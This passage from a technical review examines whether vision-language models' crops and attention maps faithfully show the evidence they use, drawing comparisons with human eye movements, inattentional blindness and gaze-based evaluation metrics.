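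*DeFacto* (2025) masks the essential evidence in some copies of the training images and random regions in others, so that a model has to learn the difference between missing evidence and mere damage. *Learning Where to Look* (2026) rewards a model for the evidence in each crop, as judged by another vision-language model, as well as for the final answer. If that judge considers only whether a crop shows the right thing, CodeV gives reason for caution, because its training also rewarded good locations. According to Ma and colleagues, *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) by Liu, Pan and colleagues rewards visual steps for their causal relevance.

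### Closed models

Li and colleagues could not examine the crops that closed commercial models make internally, because the developers do not give access to them. *VisualNeedle* (2026) avoids this problem by controlling the crop tool. The model still chooses when and where to zoom, but the researchers choose what it receives. They tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on searches for small details in crowded images:

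| What the tool returned | GPT-5.4 accuracy (%) | Gemini 3.1 Pro accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The requested crop | 31.22 | 56.00 |
| A random crop | 23.67 | 25.67 |
| A black image | 8.33 | 12.00 |

Both models depended on the content of their crops, unlike DeepEyes on VStar. Blurring or coarsening the crops also lowered accuracy to between 11% and 18%, so the drop was not specific to black images.

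How much the models depended on the requested region is less certain, because the estimate varies with the sham image used in its place. GPT-5.4 scored 22.89 points higher with the correct crop than with a black image, but only 7.55 points higher than with a random crop. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the differences were 44.00 and 30.33 points. Both models were also more accurate with random crops than without any tool. Some random crops may have contained the target by chance, which would understate the models' dependence on the requested region, so the researchers also tested crops that excluded the target. Black images may overstate that dependence, because they may disrupt a model as well as deprive it of evidence.

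Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better with the regions it chose than with random crops, which is the more cautious comparison. This suggests that its answers in this test depended partly on its crops overall, but it doesn't show that any particular answer did. The result covers only crops made through the researchers' tool, and a commercial product that crops images internally might use them differently.

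## When a model has seen the evidence but does not use it

A vision-language model can attend to or crop the right part of an image and still give a wrong answer, as in some of the crop-call failures that Ma and colleagues labelled. This matters because people easily take an attention map that highlights the right object as a sign that the answer is correct.

### Attention on the right region with a wrong answer

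Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, studied these cases with TextVQA, a collection of questions about text in photographs. A box marks the text that answers each question. The researchers compared the attention inside this box with the attention elsewhere, in three steps:

1. Record how much attention the model gives each patch as it begins its answer.
2. Divide each value by the attention the same patch gets when the instruction is to describe the image in general. This plays down attention sinks.
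3. Add up the results inside the answer's box, and divide by the average total for all boxes of that size in the image.

If the answer's box has a total attention of 6 and the average box has 2, the *attention ratio* is 3. In all four open models tested, the average ratio was above 1 in most layers, and it was about as high for wrong answers as for right ones. The researchers concluded that the models usually locate the text but fail to make out its details. However, a ratio above 1 does not mean that the answer's box got the most attention, and a few very high ratios could raise the average over thousands of questions.

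*Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a measure that is easier to interpret. The score is the probability that a random patch from the marked evidence gets more attention than a random patch from the rest of the image, so 50% is chance. The researchers used 100 examples to choose the best tenth of each model's layers. Over four sets of questions, these layers scored between 79% and 85% in six models. The deeper layers gave the evidence more attention than the rest of the image even when the answer was wrong. In one such case, the model connected "logitech" with "nano receiver", probably because the two often appear together in its training text.

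Sharply focused attention does not guarantee a right answer either. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.001 between the number of separate bright areas in an attention map and whether the answer was right, across 3,090 questions. Yet hiding the 30% of patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points in LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 in PaliGemma. Hiding random patches would also lower accuracy somewhat, so these drops probably overstate how much the choice of patches mattered. In two of the three models, a simple classifier given one layer's hidden state could tell right answers from wrong ones very well, at least on yes-or-no questions about whether an object was present. A model's hidden state can therefore indicate that an answer is likely to be wrong even when the shape of its attention map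 does not.

On some tasks, where a model attends can still help predict whether it answers correctly. *Mind's Eye* (2026), a benchmark of visual puzzles, reports a correlation of 0.34 between attention to the correct option and a right answer. Even in the quarter of cases with the most attention on the correct option, models were right only 35.7% of the time, while people scored over 80%. Part of the correlation may arise because a model attends more to an option it is about to choose. In TextVQA, attending to the right sign is less closely tied to choosing an answer, because the model still has to read the sign.

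### Highlighting and enlarging the region

If a model attends to the right region, researchers can use its attention map to alter the image and then ask the question again. *Seeing but Not Believing* darkens the areas that get little attention, to as little as half their brightness, and leaves the most-attended regions almost unchanged. Across eight models, the share of exact-match answers rose by 5.67 points on average. The largest gain was 11.1 points, for LLaVA-NeXT-7B.

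That largest gain is weak evidence about LLaVA-NeXT's own attention. Extracting its maps took too much memory, so the researchers used maps from Qwen2.5-VL-7B instead, as they did for the InternVL3.5 models. The four models that used their own maps gained 4.6 to 6.5 points. The researchers also told the models to use only words from the picture, which could by itself produce more exact matches. A control prompt that asked the models to focus on the evidence changed accuracy by less than one point, but it left out the instruction about words. No control highlighted random regions, but a cruder mask based on the last layer's attention helped less in every model, which suggests that the choice of region contributed to the gain.

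Zhang and colleagues enlarged the region instead. They first used the boxes that marked the answers to crop the images, and gave each model the crop along with the full image. When the answer filled less than 0.5% of the image, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rose from 39.4% to 70.0%, and GPT-4o's rose from 65.8% to 75.6%. When the answer filled at least 5%, the gains were only 6.3 and 2.6 points.

They then used the attention map to choose the crop, which raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on TextVQA from 47.8% to 55.2%. Crops chosen with three separate vision models raised it to 49.4% at most, so the benefit did not come merely from receiving a second picture. On VStar, accuracy rose from 42.4% to 62.3%. For that result, though, the researchers divided each photograph into blocks and computed the attention for each block separately. With a map computed from one shrunken copy of the whole photograph, accuracy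 reached only 47.6%. When the model viewed these photographs in the ordinary way, its attention apparently often failed to locate the target precisely enough to guide the crop.

### Four explanations of why zooming helps

Suppose a model calls a distant gull a crow, then answers "gull" after receiving an enlarged crop. Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, distinguish four explanations for corrections like this:

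- **Lost detail.** The model shrinks a large photograph before processing it, and the features that identify the gull disappear. The crop restores them.
- **Small size.** The features survive the shrinking, but the gull occupies too few tokens for the model to recognise it.
- **Distracting background.** The model could recognise the gull if there were less around it.
- **Unused tokens.** The tokens already contain the answer, but the model does not use it.

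An ordinary zoom can't tell these explanations apart, because it supplies new pixels, gives the gull more tokens and removes its surroundings at once. Zhang and colleagues took the improvement from their crops as proof that small size caused the errors, but the crops could have helped by restoring lost detail.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *HiDe* that the background keeps models from using evidence they have seen. On VStar, enlarging whole photographs did not reliably improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it on questions about several objects. With the size fixed, accuracy rose steadily as more of the background was masked. Cutting away the masked areas, which left the model fewer empty tokens to process, raised it further. But masking everything except the target also shows the model which object the question is about, so some of the improvement may come from that hint.

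### Testing the explanations one failure at a time

Ge and colleagues tested the four explanations on 2,753 wrong answers that zooming in had corrected. The answers came from three open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-8B, on VStar, TextVQA and ZoomBench, another set of questions about fine detail. They included a wrong answer only if a crop of the marked region corrected it and a random crop of the same size did not.

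The researchers reconstructed the exact shrunken image that each model had received. They kept this first image fixed and varied the second look, from the cheapest to the most expensive:

1. **Reuse.** The model receives the tokens it had already computed for the region, either in addition to the full image's tokens or without the background tokens.
2. **Isolation.** The researchers mask the background, or crop the region from the shrunken image without enlarging it.
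3. **Enlargement.** They crop the region from the shrunken image and enlarge it, which gives it more tokens but adds no detail.
4. **New pixels.** They crop the region from the original photograph.

Every second look had its own sham control. A second look counted as a fix only if the model answered correctly and gave the correct answer a higher probability than all the alternatives combined. Each failure was categorized by the least demanding second look that fixed it when that look's sham control did not.

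Qwen2.5-VL needed a different change to the input for each of three VStar photographs before it answered correctly. For one with a dog, isolating the relevant region was enough. In another, a bag's purple colour was already visible in the small crop, but the model answered correctly only after the researchers enlarged the same pixels. In the third, it called a spider on a sail a bird until it received pixels from the original photograph.

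When the first image had one-seventeenth as many pixels as the original, enlarging the pixels the model had already received fixed 47% to 73% of the failures, depending on the model and the question set. Enlarging a random region fixed 1% to 3%. Most of these failures therefore had a cause other than missing pixels. The typical VStar target took up four of Qwen2.5-VL's tokens in the first image, while the enlarged crop took up about 256.

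As a further control, the researchers shrank a crop from the original photograph until it had as few tokens as the unenlarged crop. The two crops fixed nearly the same failures, so the benefit of enlargement came from the extra tokens.

These are the percentages of Qwen2.5-VL's failures in each category:

| Questions | Reduction in pixels | Reuse | Isolation | Enlargement | New pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
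| VStar | 17 times | 9 | 17 | 45 | 28 |
| VStar | 4 times | 21 | 17 | 40 | 21 |
| ZoomBench | 17 times | 9 | 14 | 40 | 38 |
| ZoomBench | 4 times | 19 | 28 | 29 | 24 |
| TextVQA | 18 times | 6 | 9 | 33 | 51 |
| TextVQA | 4 times | 22 | 17 | 37 | 24 |

The enlargement column excludes failures fixed by a look that took less compute, so its figures are lower than the 47% to 73% above. Across all three models at the strongest reduction, reusing tokens fixed 4% to 19% of failures. New pixels were necessary for an average of 23% of failures on VStar, 41% on ZoomBench and 50% on TextVQA. When the number of pixels was reduced only fourfold, these averages fell to 12%, 23% and 23%.

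The need for new pixels also fell when the questions were held fixed. In 304 cases from VStar and ZoomBench, a zoom corrected the same model on the same question at both levels of reduction. Of these, 45% needed new pixels at the stronger reduction and 16% at the weaker one.

Even these figures probably overstate the need for new pixels, because the main test enlarged each region by only one amount. When Ge and colleagues tried a range of sizes, most of the benefit for objects came at 6 to 12 times the original width and height, or 36 to 144 times as many tokens. For text, the benefit levelled off at about 4 times, and enlarging the region much further gave worse results. If success at any size counts, 68% to 94% of the failures needed no new pixels. Luck can't explain most of these successes, even though trying many sizes gives more chances for a lucky answer, because random regions succeeded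 at some size in only 2% to 14% of cases.

### Where each explanation holds

Lost detail explains a minority of the failures in most conditions, but its share grows when the model shrinks the image more. Each time the reduction in pixels doubled, the odds that a failure needed new pixels rose by a factor of 1.5 to 1.6. Failures involving text needed new pixels most often, perhaps because blurring a few strokes can make a word unreadable, while a bag's color is still visible in a blurred image.

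Small size is the explanation with the broadest support. Zooming in raised the accuracy of the two Qwen models by 11 to 15 points even when they received VStar photographs at full resolution, so that the zoom could add no pixels. Lost detail therefore cannot explain those gains, although removing the background could also have contributed to them.

The background matters more when the first image is close to full resolution, which fits the masking results in *HiDe*. Ge and colleagues also show why such results need a control. On VStar and ZoomBench, masking everything except the target fixed 23% to 38% of failures, depending on the model, but masking everything except a random region fixed 9% to 15%, even though that usually hid the target.

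The two studies enlarged different things, which may be why their results on enlargement seem to conflict. Enlarging a whole photograph adds tokens for both the target and the background, while enlarging a crop adds them only for the target. A model may need the target both to be larger and to take up a larger share of the tokens.

The explanation that models fail to use tokens they already have has the weakest support, at least in the simple form tested. Adding the region's existing tokens a second time fixed 4% to 9% of failures on VStar and ZoomBench, while adding random tokens fixed 1% to 4%. More elaborate methods that pass information from a model's middle layers to its answer might fix more. The failure categories are also based on how much computation a fix takes, so they do not match the explanations exactly. For example, a failure counts as reuse if the model succeeds when it receives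 only the region's existing tokens, even though removing the background tokens may have caused the success.

These results make "seeing but not believing" a doubtful description of many such errors. A model can attend to the right place when only four tokens represent it, and those tokens may not contain the answer in a form the model can use. The darkening method in *Seeing but Not Believing* adds no pixels or tokens, so its gains are closer to those from isolation. They suggest that the model sometimes answered wrongly because it failed to use evidence it had already received, but not that this is the usual cause of errors.

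If a zoom corrects a model's answer and a random crop does not, that is good evidence that the zoomed region mattered. It does not show what the model lacked before the zoom. If the model that mistook the gull for a crow corrects itself after a zoom, the first image may already have contained every pixel it needed. The record of crop calls would look the same whether or not it did, but enlarging the pixels from the first image would test this.

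### When the model has to find the region itself

Ge and colleagues used marked regions throughout the main study, so their results describe what a model needs once something else has found the target. They also asked the models to draw their own boxes on the shrunken images. At the strongest reduction, these boxes covered the centre of the target for only 19% to 62% of VStar and ZoomBench questions, depending on the model and question set. When the models' boxes replaced the marked regions, 33% to 78% of the previously fixable failures could no longer be fixed by any second look.

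This finding is hard to reconcile with the claim that models attend to the right part of an image, although the two findings rest on different measures. A model might give the right patch extra attention and still output the wrong coordinates. Ge and colleagues did not measure attention, so their data cannot show how often that happened.

The study also covers only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and its questions are mostly about small, easily named targets. It leaves out the many failures that zooming does not fix. On ZoomBench at the strongest reduction, Qwen2.5-VL met the study's standard for a correct answer on only 39% of questions, even with a crop of the right region. Larger models' results may be distributed differently among the four categories. GPT-4o also improved with crops, so zooming can help a commercial model too, but that experiment changed size, surroundings and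 pixels together, so it can't show why crops helped.

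## How eye movements relate to what people use

People take in a good deal from places they never look at directly, and they can look straight at something without noticing it. Yet people often judge a model's record of looking by comparing it with human gaze, on the assumption that gaze shows what a person used. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026), for example, calls human fixations a "validated proxy" for visual attention.

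### What the eye takes in

The *fovea*, the small central part of the retina that provides sharp vision, covers roughly the middle one or two degrees of the visual field. In an experiment in *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers* (Adeli, Ahn and colleagues, 2026), the screen filled 30 by 22 degrees of each viewer's visual field, so a circle two degrees wide would cover about half a per cent of the screen.

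Visual sharpness falls off quickly outside the fovea, so people have to keep moving their eyes. According to *Predicting Cognitive State from Eye Movements*, they do so about three or four times a second. A *saccade* is the fast jump from one point to another, and a *fixation* is the pause between two jumps, typically lasting a fifth to a third of a second. The brain suppresses visual input during saccades, so people take in information almost entirely during fixations.

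The eye is never still, even during a fixation. *No evidence for confounding orientation-dependent fixational eye movements under baseline conditions* describes a slow drift and tiny jumps of up to half a degree, which occur once or twice a second. Without these movements, the image would fade. Eye-tracking software therefore needs a rule for what counts as a saccade, and the fixations it lists depend partly on that rule. Adeli and colleagues, for example, used thresholds of 30 degrees per second for speed and 8,000 degrees per second squared for acceleration.

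Peripheral vision is too coarse for reading small print, but it is good enough for recognising a kitchen or a street. People can usually name the type of scene in a photograph even when its centre is hidden. A plot of their fixations would not show what peripheral vision contributed, just as the boxes in AdaptiveNN do not show what the model got from its blurred view of the whole image.

### Attending without looking

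*Covert attention* means attending to a place without moving the eyes to it. In experiments that Michael Posner published in 1980, people kept their eyes on a central point while a cue indicated where a light would probably appear. They responded faster when the light appeared in the cued place than when it appeared elsewhere.

The experiment by Adeli and colleagues shows that a gaze record can omit places people use. They showed 72 students photographs with two dots on them and asked whether both dots were on the same object. One dot was at the centre and the other was about 3 or 6 degrees away. The trial ended if a student's gaze moved more than one degree from the central dot. The students still answered correctly 90% of the time. A gaze plot would show every completed trial as a fixation on the central dot, even though the answer also depended on what was at the other dot, well outside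 the fovea.

### Looking without seeing

*Inattentional blindness* is the failure to notice something unexpected while concentrating on another task. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* summarises a study in which Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) tested 24 experienced radiologists for it. Each radiologist searched five CT scans of lungs for nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. Each scan had 100 to 500 images and an average of ten nodules. The researchers added a picture of a gorilla, 48 times larger than the average nodule, to the last scan. It faded in and out over five images, close to a nodule.

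Twenty of the 24 radiologists did not report the gorilla, although they spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the images that contained it. Eye tracking showed that 12 of the 20 had looked directly at it. The gorilla may have been easier to ignore because it was dark and the nodules were bright.

The gaze record distinguished the 12 who looked at the gorilla from the eight who did not, but it could not show what happened after those 12 looked at it. They may never have become aware of the gorilla, or they may have noticed it briefly and forgotten it before anyone asked. Their visual systems may also have used its pixels to rule it out as a nodule. In any of these cases, fixating on a large, visible object did not mean that the person could report it.

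Radiologists can also miss unexpected objects that matter to the patient. The review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* found five papers on the effect in radiology. The unexpected objects in those papers included a large breast mass.

### How the task changes gaze

In the 1960s, the English translation of a book by Alfred Yarbus made his experiments on gaze and tasks widely known. He gave one person seven different instructions for viewing Ilya Repin's painting of a man returning unexpectedly to his family, and recorded three minutes of eye movements under each. The person's gaze followed a different pattern each time. Yarbus concluded that the eyes fixate on things that "carry or may carry essential or useful information". The words "may carry" imply that people look where they expect to find something useful, whether or not they then use it.

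Fačevicová, Vymazal and Popelka (2026) repeated the experiment in *Advancing eye movement analysis through compositional modeling* with 144 people, who could look for as long as they liked. They divided the painting into seven regions and measured how each viewer split their time among them. When viewers had no specific question to answer, they spent about a third of their time on the background. When estimating how long the visitor had been away, they spent more than half their time on him. They almost ignored the furniture when estimating people's ages.

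The researchers then used a simple statistical classifier to infer the task from the split of viewing time alone. It was right 51.7% of the time, compared with about 14% for guessing among seven tasks. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, so some of the differences between tasks could come from growing familiarity with the painting. But this is unlikely to explain why viewers looked mostly at the visitor when the question was about him.

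Earlier attempts to infer a viewer's task from their gaze gave conflicting results. As Fačevicová and colleagues recount, Greene and colleagues could not do it reliably, but Borji and Itti did better than chance on the same data using different methods. Haji-Abolhassani and Clark repeated the experiment and succeeded with a model of how gaze moves from place to place. The original gaze data therefore did contain information about the task, which the first analysis missed.

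*The Changing Landscape*, a review of eye movements in scenes, describes a study by Castelhano and colleagues in which people's task changed where they looked but not how long each fixation lasted.

People given the same question can also look in different places. In the new experiment, viewers differed most when estimating how long the visitor had been away. A measure of variation in how they divided their time was 17.62 for this question and between about 5 and 10 for the others. For such a question, there may be no single human pattern to compare a model with.

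The way researchers divide up a picture also affects the result. In an earlier replication by DeAngelus and Pelz, viewers who had to guess what the family had been doing before the visitor arrived spent about half of their time on the furniture, especially the tabletop. Fačevicová and colleagues found about 15% on the furniture and 30% on the children. They suggest that the results may differ because the children are so close to the tabletop.

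Gaze is therefore a fairly good guide to what a person is trying to find out, but a weaker one to what determined their answer. Someone who looks mostly at the visitor may still use the family's startled faces, seen briefly or in peripheral vision, to judge how long he has been away.

### Choosing the next fixation

Many researchers describe the choice of the next fixation as a competition on a *priority map*, which assigns a value to every place in view. A place's value increases with its *salience*, or how strongly it stands out from its surroundings. Value is also higher for objects relevant to the task and for places where the viewer knows those objects usually are, so a person looking for a clock checks the walls. The eyes tend to go to the place with the highest value, and recently visited places lose value for a while.

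Saccader similarly scores every location, takes the highest-scoring one and marks it as used. But glimpse models and soft attention work differently from human vision in several ways that affect how to interpret their records.

During every fixation, peripheral vision supplies new information that guides the eyes and contributes to what the person perceives. RAM with one small patch has no peripheral view, and DRAM uses its blurred view of the whole image only to choose locations. AdaptiveNN is closer to human vision because its blurred view also contributes to the answer, but like DRAM, it takes that view only once. A standard vision transformer has no fovea or periphery because it processes every patch at the same sharpness.

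People keep only part of what they saw in earlier fixations. DeAngelus and Pelz, like Yarbus, found that viewers eventually revisited the same regions in cycles, perhaps to refresh their memory or check a detail. RAM also keeps only a compressed summary of earlier glimpses in its state. A vision-language model that makes crop calls keeps the original image and every crop in its input. *From generative AI to the brain* (2025) compares this kind of store, a transformer's context window, to working memory. A vision transformer that classifies one photograph in a single pass has no earlier glimpses to store.

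Moving the eyes takes time, and a person gets little useful information during the movement, so a long saccade suggests that the person expected the new location to be worth the move. RAM's reward depends only on the final label, so a jump across the whole image is penalized no more than a move of one pixel. A long jump by RAM is therefore weaker evidence of an expected benefit.

Human attention strengthens the processing of some things and weakens it for others, usually without excluding them completely. Hard attention, at least in a model such as Saccader, does completely exclude unselected areas from the part of the model that reads the glimpses. With soft attention, a larger weight on one token leaves less for the rest, but the residual connection still carries every token's own content to the next layer. A dark area on an attention map therefore does not show that the model has suppressed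 that part of the image.

Human vision also relies on *feedback*, in which signals from higher brain regions change how earlier regions process the same image. In a talk listed in the Vision Sciences Society's *Using deep networks to re-imagine object-based attention and perception*, Papale, Self and Roelfsema describe an artificial network that separates objects in cluttered scenes using only such feedback. Glimpse models have a limited form of feedback, because what they have already processed determines which patch they receive next. In a standard vision transformer, information passes only from earlier layers to later ones.

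### Whether self-attention is attention

One of the two main arguments in Mehrani and Tsotsos (2023), *Self-attention in vision transformers performs perceptual grouping, not attention*, is that vision transformers lack feedback. Without it, they argue, a vision transformer could reproduce at most the part of human attention that responds to salience, not the part that depends on goals and expectations.

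Mehrani and Tsotsos's other argument concerns the calculation in *self-attention*, which is soft attention among the tokens of one input. They treat the match between one token's query and another's key as a measure of similarity. Each token takes in more from the tokens it resembles, so similar tokens become more alike. They compare this to perceptual grouping, as when a person sees red dots scattered among blue ones as belonging together.

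They tested grouping with 1,800 artificial images. Each showed rows of shapes from two groups that differed in one feature, such as colour or size. They measured the output of each attention module over both groups and computed:

*grouping index* = |*A*₁ − *A*₂| / (*A*₁ + *A*₂)

Here *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the average values for the two groups. If these are 0.6 and 0.3, the index is 0.33. The average index was clearly above 0 in almost every layer of the five transformer families tested.

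An index above 0 is easy to reach, because any part of the output that responds differently to red and blue shapes will raise it. The shapes' tokens may already have differed before the attention module. Comparing the index before and after the module would show how much grouping the module added.

The second experiment tested whether the modules highlight an item that stands out. Some images contained a grid of 49 shapes, one of which differed in colour, orientation or size. The researchers averaged a module's output into a map, checked its highest point, masked that point and repeated until they found the odd shape. For a standard vision transformer, random search would find it within 100 attempts 40% of the time. Most models' last-layer maps did no better than chance. In photographs of similar objects where one differed, the maps usually had a lower peak on the odd object than on the others.

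These results are evidence against the idea that self-attention modules highlight whatever stands out to people. They apply less directly to ordinary heat maps of the class token's weights, because Mehrani and Tsotsos excluded that token and measured the modules' output rather than their weights.

Later work challenges the claim that self-attention only groups similar things. Because queries and keys come from different matrices, a wing token's query can match a beak token's key even if the two tokens are different. In *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024) analysed these matrices in many models. Early layers attended more to similar tokens. Later layers, especially in models trained to classify, gave more attention to dissimilar tokens, which can provide useful context.

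*Beyond the Doors of Perception* (2024) found two stages in transformers that compare objects. Tokens first attended mainly to other tokens in the same object, and later to tokens in the objects being compared. The grouping account fits the first stage well but doesn't cover the second.

Grouping can also involve more than similar appearance. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) tested whether a simple classifier could use the tokens for two image patches to tell if the patches belonged to the same object. With tokens from DINOv2, the classifier distinguished overlapping deer and matched separated parts of the same deer.

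Another response is that transformers do group tokens, but that this makes them similar to human attention, since people also attend to whole objects. *Affinity-based Attention in Self-supervised Transformers Predicts Dynamics of Object Grouping in Humans* (2023) makes this connection. Adeli and colleagues, in their later two-dot experiment, trained a small classifier to answer the students' question from each model's features for the two dots. The classifier was right 91.9% of the time with features from DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, but only 70.6% to 72.2% of the time with features from similar transformers trained on labels. With features from a convolutional network trained to imitate a DINOv3 transformer, it was right 86.7% of the time. The convolutional network has no self-attention, so features can contain information about objects without it, although this network learned its features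 from a transformer.

These findings don't change the fact that vision transformers lack feedback, so that part of the original argument still holds. The lack of feedback matters less for vision-language models, because their input includes the question. The task can therefore affect how much the text tokens attend to each part of the image, even though information passes only from earlier layers to later ones.

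A patch may be bright on an attention map because it belongs to the same object as the token attending to it, or because it provides context for that token. Neither explanation means the model attended to the patch as a person would.

### Models that stay put or keep jumping

People look closely at one area and also jump to new ones. Pan, Yonekura and Kuniyoshi (2025), in *Emergence of Fixational and Saccadic Movements in a Multi-Level Recurrent Attention Model*, report that earlier glimpse models mostly do one or the other. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of clothes, the earlier model RAM kept jumping to new places, while another, DRAM, stayed within a small area. Their model, MRAM, often stayed near a distinctive feature and occasionally made a longer jump.

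As in EVA, the lower of MRAM's two recurrent layers chooses locations and the upper one produces the answer. The researchers compare the lower layer to the superior colliculus, a brain area that helps control eye movements, and the upper layer to the visual cortex. They also describe feedback between the layers, but this is only a reward baseline like RAM's, so it doesn't affect where the trained model places its glimpses.

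To measure the movements, Pan and colleagues grouped successive glimpses less than 6 pixels apart into one fixation, then plotted how long the fixations lasted and how far the glimpses jumped. For example, if five glimpses fall on a horizontal line at pixels 5, 7, 8, 20 and 21, the first three form one fixation and the last two form another, with a jump of 12 pixels between them.

This rule is loose for images only 28 pixels wide. A model could cross most of the picture in four consecutive 5-pixel moves, and the rule would count them as a single fixation. Each horizontal move of 5 pixels would also replace five-eighths of the pixels in the model's 8-by-8-pixel window.

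The researchers think DRAM's glimpses stay close together because its blurred view of the whole image already provides so much information. If so, a cluster of glimpses may look like careful inspection even though the model has little need for them. Removing the blurred view lowered DRAM's accuracy with 12 glimpses from 89.56% to 87.21%, so the view helped, but this doesn't show that it caused the clustering.

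They also suggest that RAM's constant movement takes it away from the target, so extra glimpses can lower its accuracy. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 99.05% with seven glimpses to 98.69% with ten, but on clothes it rose from 88.68% with seven to 90.19% with twelve.

MRAM reached 91.79% accuracy on pictures of clothes with twelve glimpses, the highest of the three models. Pan and colleagues describe its movements as more human-like, but they compared them with published findings on human gaze and did not record anyone looking at the same pictures. They also used only one random seed, so another training run might produce different movements. The higher accuracy does not show that mixing pauses and jumps helped, because MRAM's two-layer design could have improved classification by itself. Restricting the trained model's glimpses to one area would show whether its accuracy depends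 on the jumps.

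## Whether agreement with human gaze is evidence of faithfulness

Researchers often judge an attention map by how closely it matches where people look. To compare the two, they turn people's fixations on an image into a second map, by placing a blurred spot at each fixation and adding the spots together. They then compare the maps place by place, usually with one of these measures:

- *Pearson correlation* compares the values in the two maps. It is 1 when they rise and fall together exactly, 0 when they are unrelated, and negative when one tends to be high where the other is low.
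- *Rank correlation* uses the same scale but compares only the order of the places, from highest to lowest.
- *AUC* is the probability that the model's map gives a higher value to a place that people often fixated than to another place in the same image. Guessing scores 0.5.

People viewing the same picture don't look at exactly the same places, so researchers also compute a *human ceiling*, often the average score from comparing one person's gaze map with another's. If the ceiling is 0.27 and a model scores 0.24, the model has reached 89% of the ceiling. A map can exceed this kind of ceiling. For example, an average of many people's gaze usually predicts one viewer's gaze better than another single viewer's does, because averaging removes individual quirks.

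### How much the middle of the picture is worth

People tend to look near the middle of a picture. According to *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026), this *centre bias* arises mainly because photographers place their subjects there and because viewers habitually start there. A map can therefore match gaze fairly well without using the image at all. In this invented example, five vertical strips make up a photograph of a gull, and each map divides 100 points among them:

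| Map | Strip 1 | Strip 2 | Strip 3 | Strip 4 | Strip 5 | Pearson correlation with gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's gaze | 10 | 40 | 30 | 15 | 5 | |
| Fixed centre map | 5 | 20 | 50 | 20 | 5 | 0.63 |
| Faithful map of a classifier that uses the water | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 60 | −0.58 |

The fixed map is the same for every photograph, yet it scores 0.63. The map in the last row correctly marks the water at the right edge, which this classifier relies on, but it scores −0.58.

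One precaution is to report the score of a centre map next to the model's. Another is *shuffled AUC*, which takes the comparison places from points that people fixated in other images, so that a map gains nothing by favouring the middle. Researchers can also compute a partial correlation, which estimates how much agreement is left after allowing for the centre:

(*a* − *bc*) / √((1 − *b*²)(1 − *c*²))

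Here *a* is the correlation between the model's map and gaze, *b* between the model's map and the centre map, and *c* between gaze and the centre map. If *a* is 0.6, *b* is 0.8 and *c* is 0.6, the result is 0.12 / 0.48 = 0.25, so most of the apparent agreement arose because the model's map and gaze both correlate with the centre map.

These corrections show whether a map varies with the image as human gaze does. The corrected score still doesn't measure faithfulness, because the model itself can have a centre bias. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* investigates whether CLIP models recognise objects less well away from the middle of an image. A faithful map of a model with that weakness should be brightest in the middle, so the corrections would lower its score.

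### Sharpening a blurred photograph

*Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* (Das, Agrawal and colleagues, 2016) was an early large comparison of people and attention models. About 800 online workers received blurred photographs with questions and sharpened regions by rubbing them with the mouse. In the most successful of three versions of the task, workers also received the correct answer and had to sharpen as little as possible while still allowing somebody else to answer.

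A second group of people then answered the questions from the partly sharpened photographs. They were right 78.7% of the time, compared with 80.0% for people who saw the originals. This is an insertion test with people in place of the model, and it shows that the sharpened regions and the blurred background together gave people nearly enough information to answer. It doesn't show which regions the workers who did the sharpening would have used to find the answers, since they already knew them.

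Das and colleagues compared these maps with attention maps from two question-answering models:

| Map | Rank correlation with the human maps |
|---|---|
| Another person's map | 0.623 |
| Judd saliency, which predicts gaze when people have no question to answer | 0.497 |
| Fixed centre map | 0.458 |
| Models' attention maps | 0.246 to 0.264 |
| Random map | 0.000 |

The centre map takes no account of the photograph or the question, but it matched people much better than either model did.

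To remove the centre bias, Das and colleagues discarded every human map that correlated positively with the centre map. On the remaining maps, the models scored 0.038 to 0.114 and Judd saliency scored −0.063. The researchers concluded that the models' maps follow people's question-driven attention better than a general gaze predictor does. This is weak evidence, because the selection kept only cases where people had avoided the middle, and Judd saliency maps, which correlate at 0.877 with the centre map, were bound to do badly on those cases.

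### Captioning models compared with a centre map

Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, used partial correlation, which keeps all the images. They tracked the eyes of 49 people looking at 200 photographs. Twenty-two of the people described the scene, and the other 27 described what someone in the photograph was paying attention to.

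The researchers trained four captioning models on the same data. Each combined an image network, either a convolutional network or a vision transformer, with a text generator, either a transformer or an *LSTM*, a type of recurrent network. They also tested two large vision-language models, Molmo 7B-D and Qwen3.5 9B. These are the results for describing the scene, as percentages of the human ceiling:

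| Map | Before removing centre bias | After |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network with LSTM | 89 | 54 |
| Vision transformer with LSTM | 83 | 63 |
| Convolutional network with transformer | 61 | 48 |
| Vision transformer with transformer | 48 | 36 |
| Molmo | 94 | 89 |
| Qwen3.5 | 66 | 32 |
| GBVS, the older gaze model | 92 | 21 |
| Average gaze on the other 199 photographs | 94 | −3 |

The centre map here is the average gaze on other photographs, and it matched human gaze better than any of the four trained models did. Molmo's uncorrected score was about the same, but the correction barely lowered it, so its map does follow the contents of each image. The human ceiling was only 0.248, so even 94% of it is a modest correlation.

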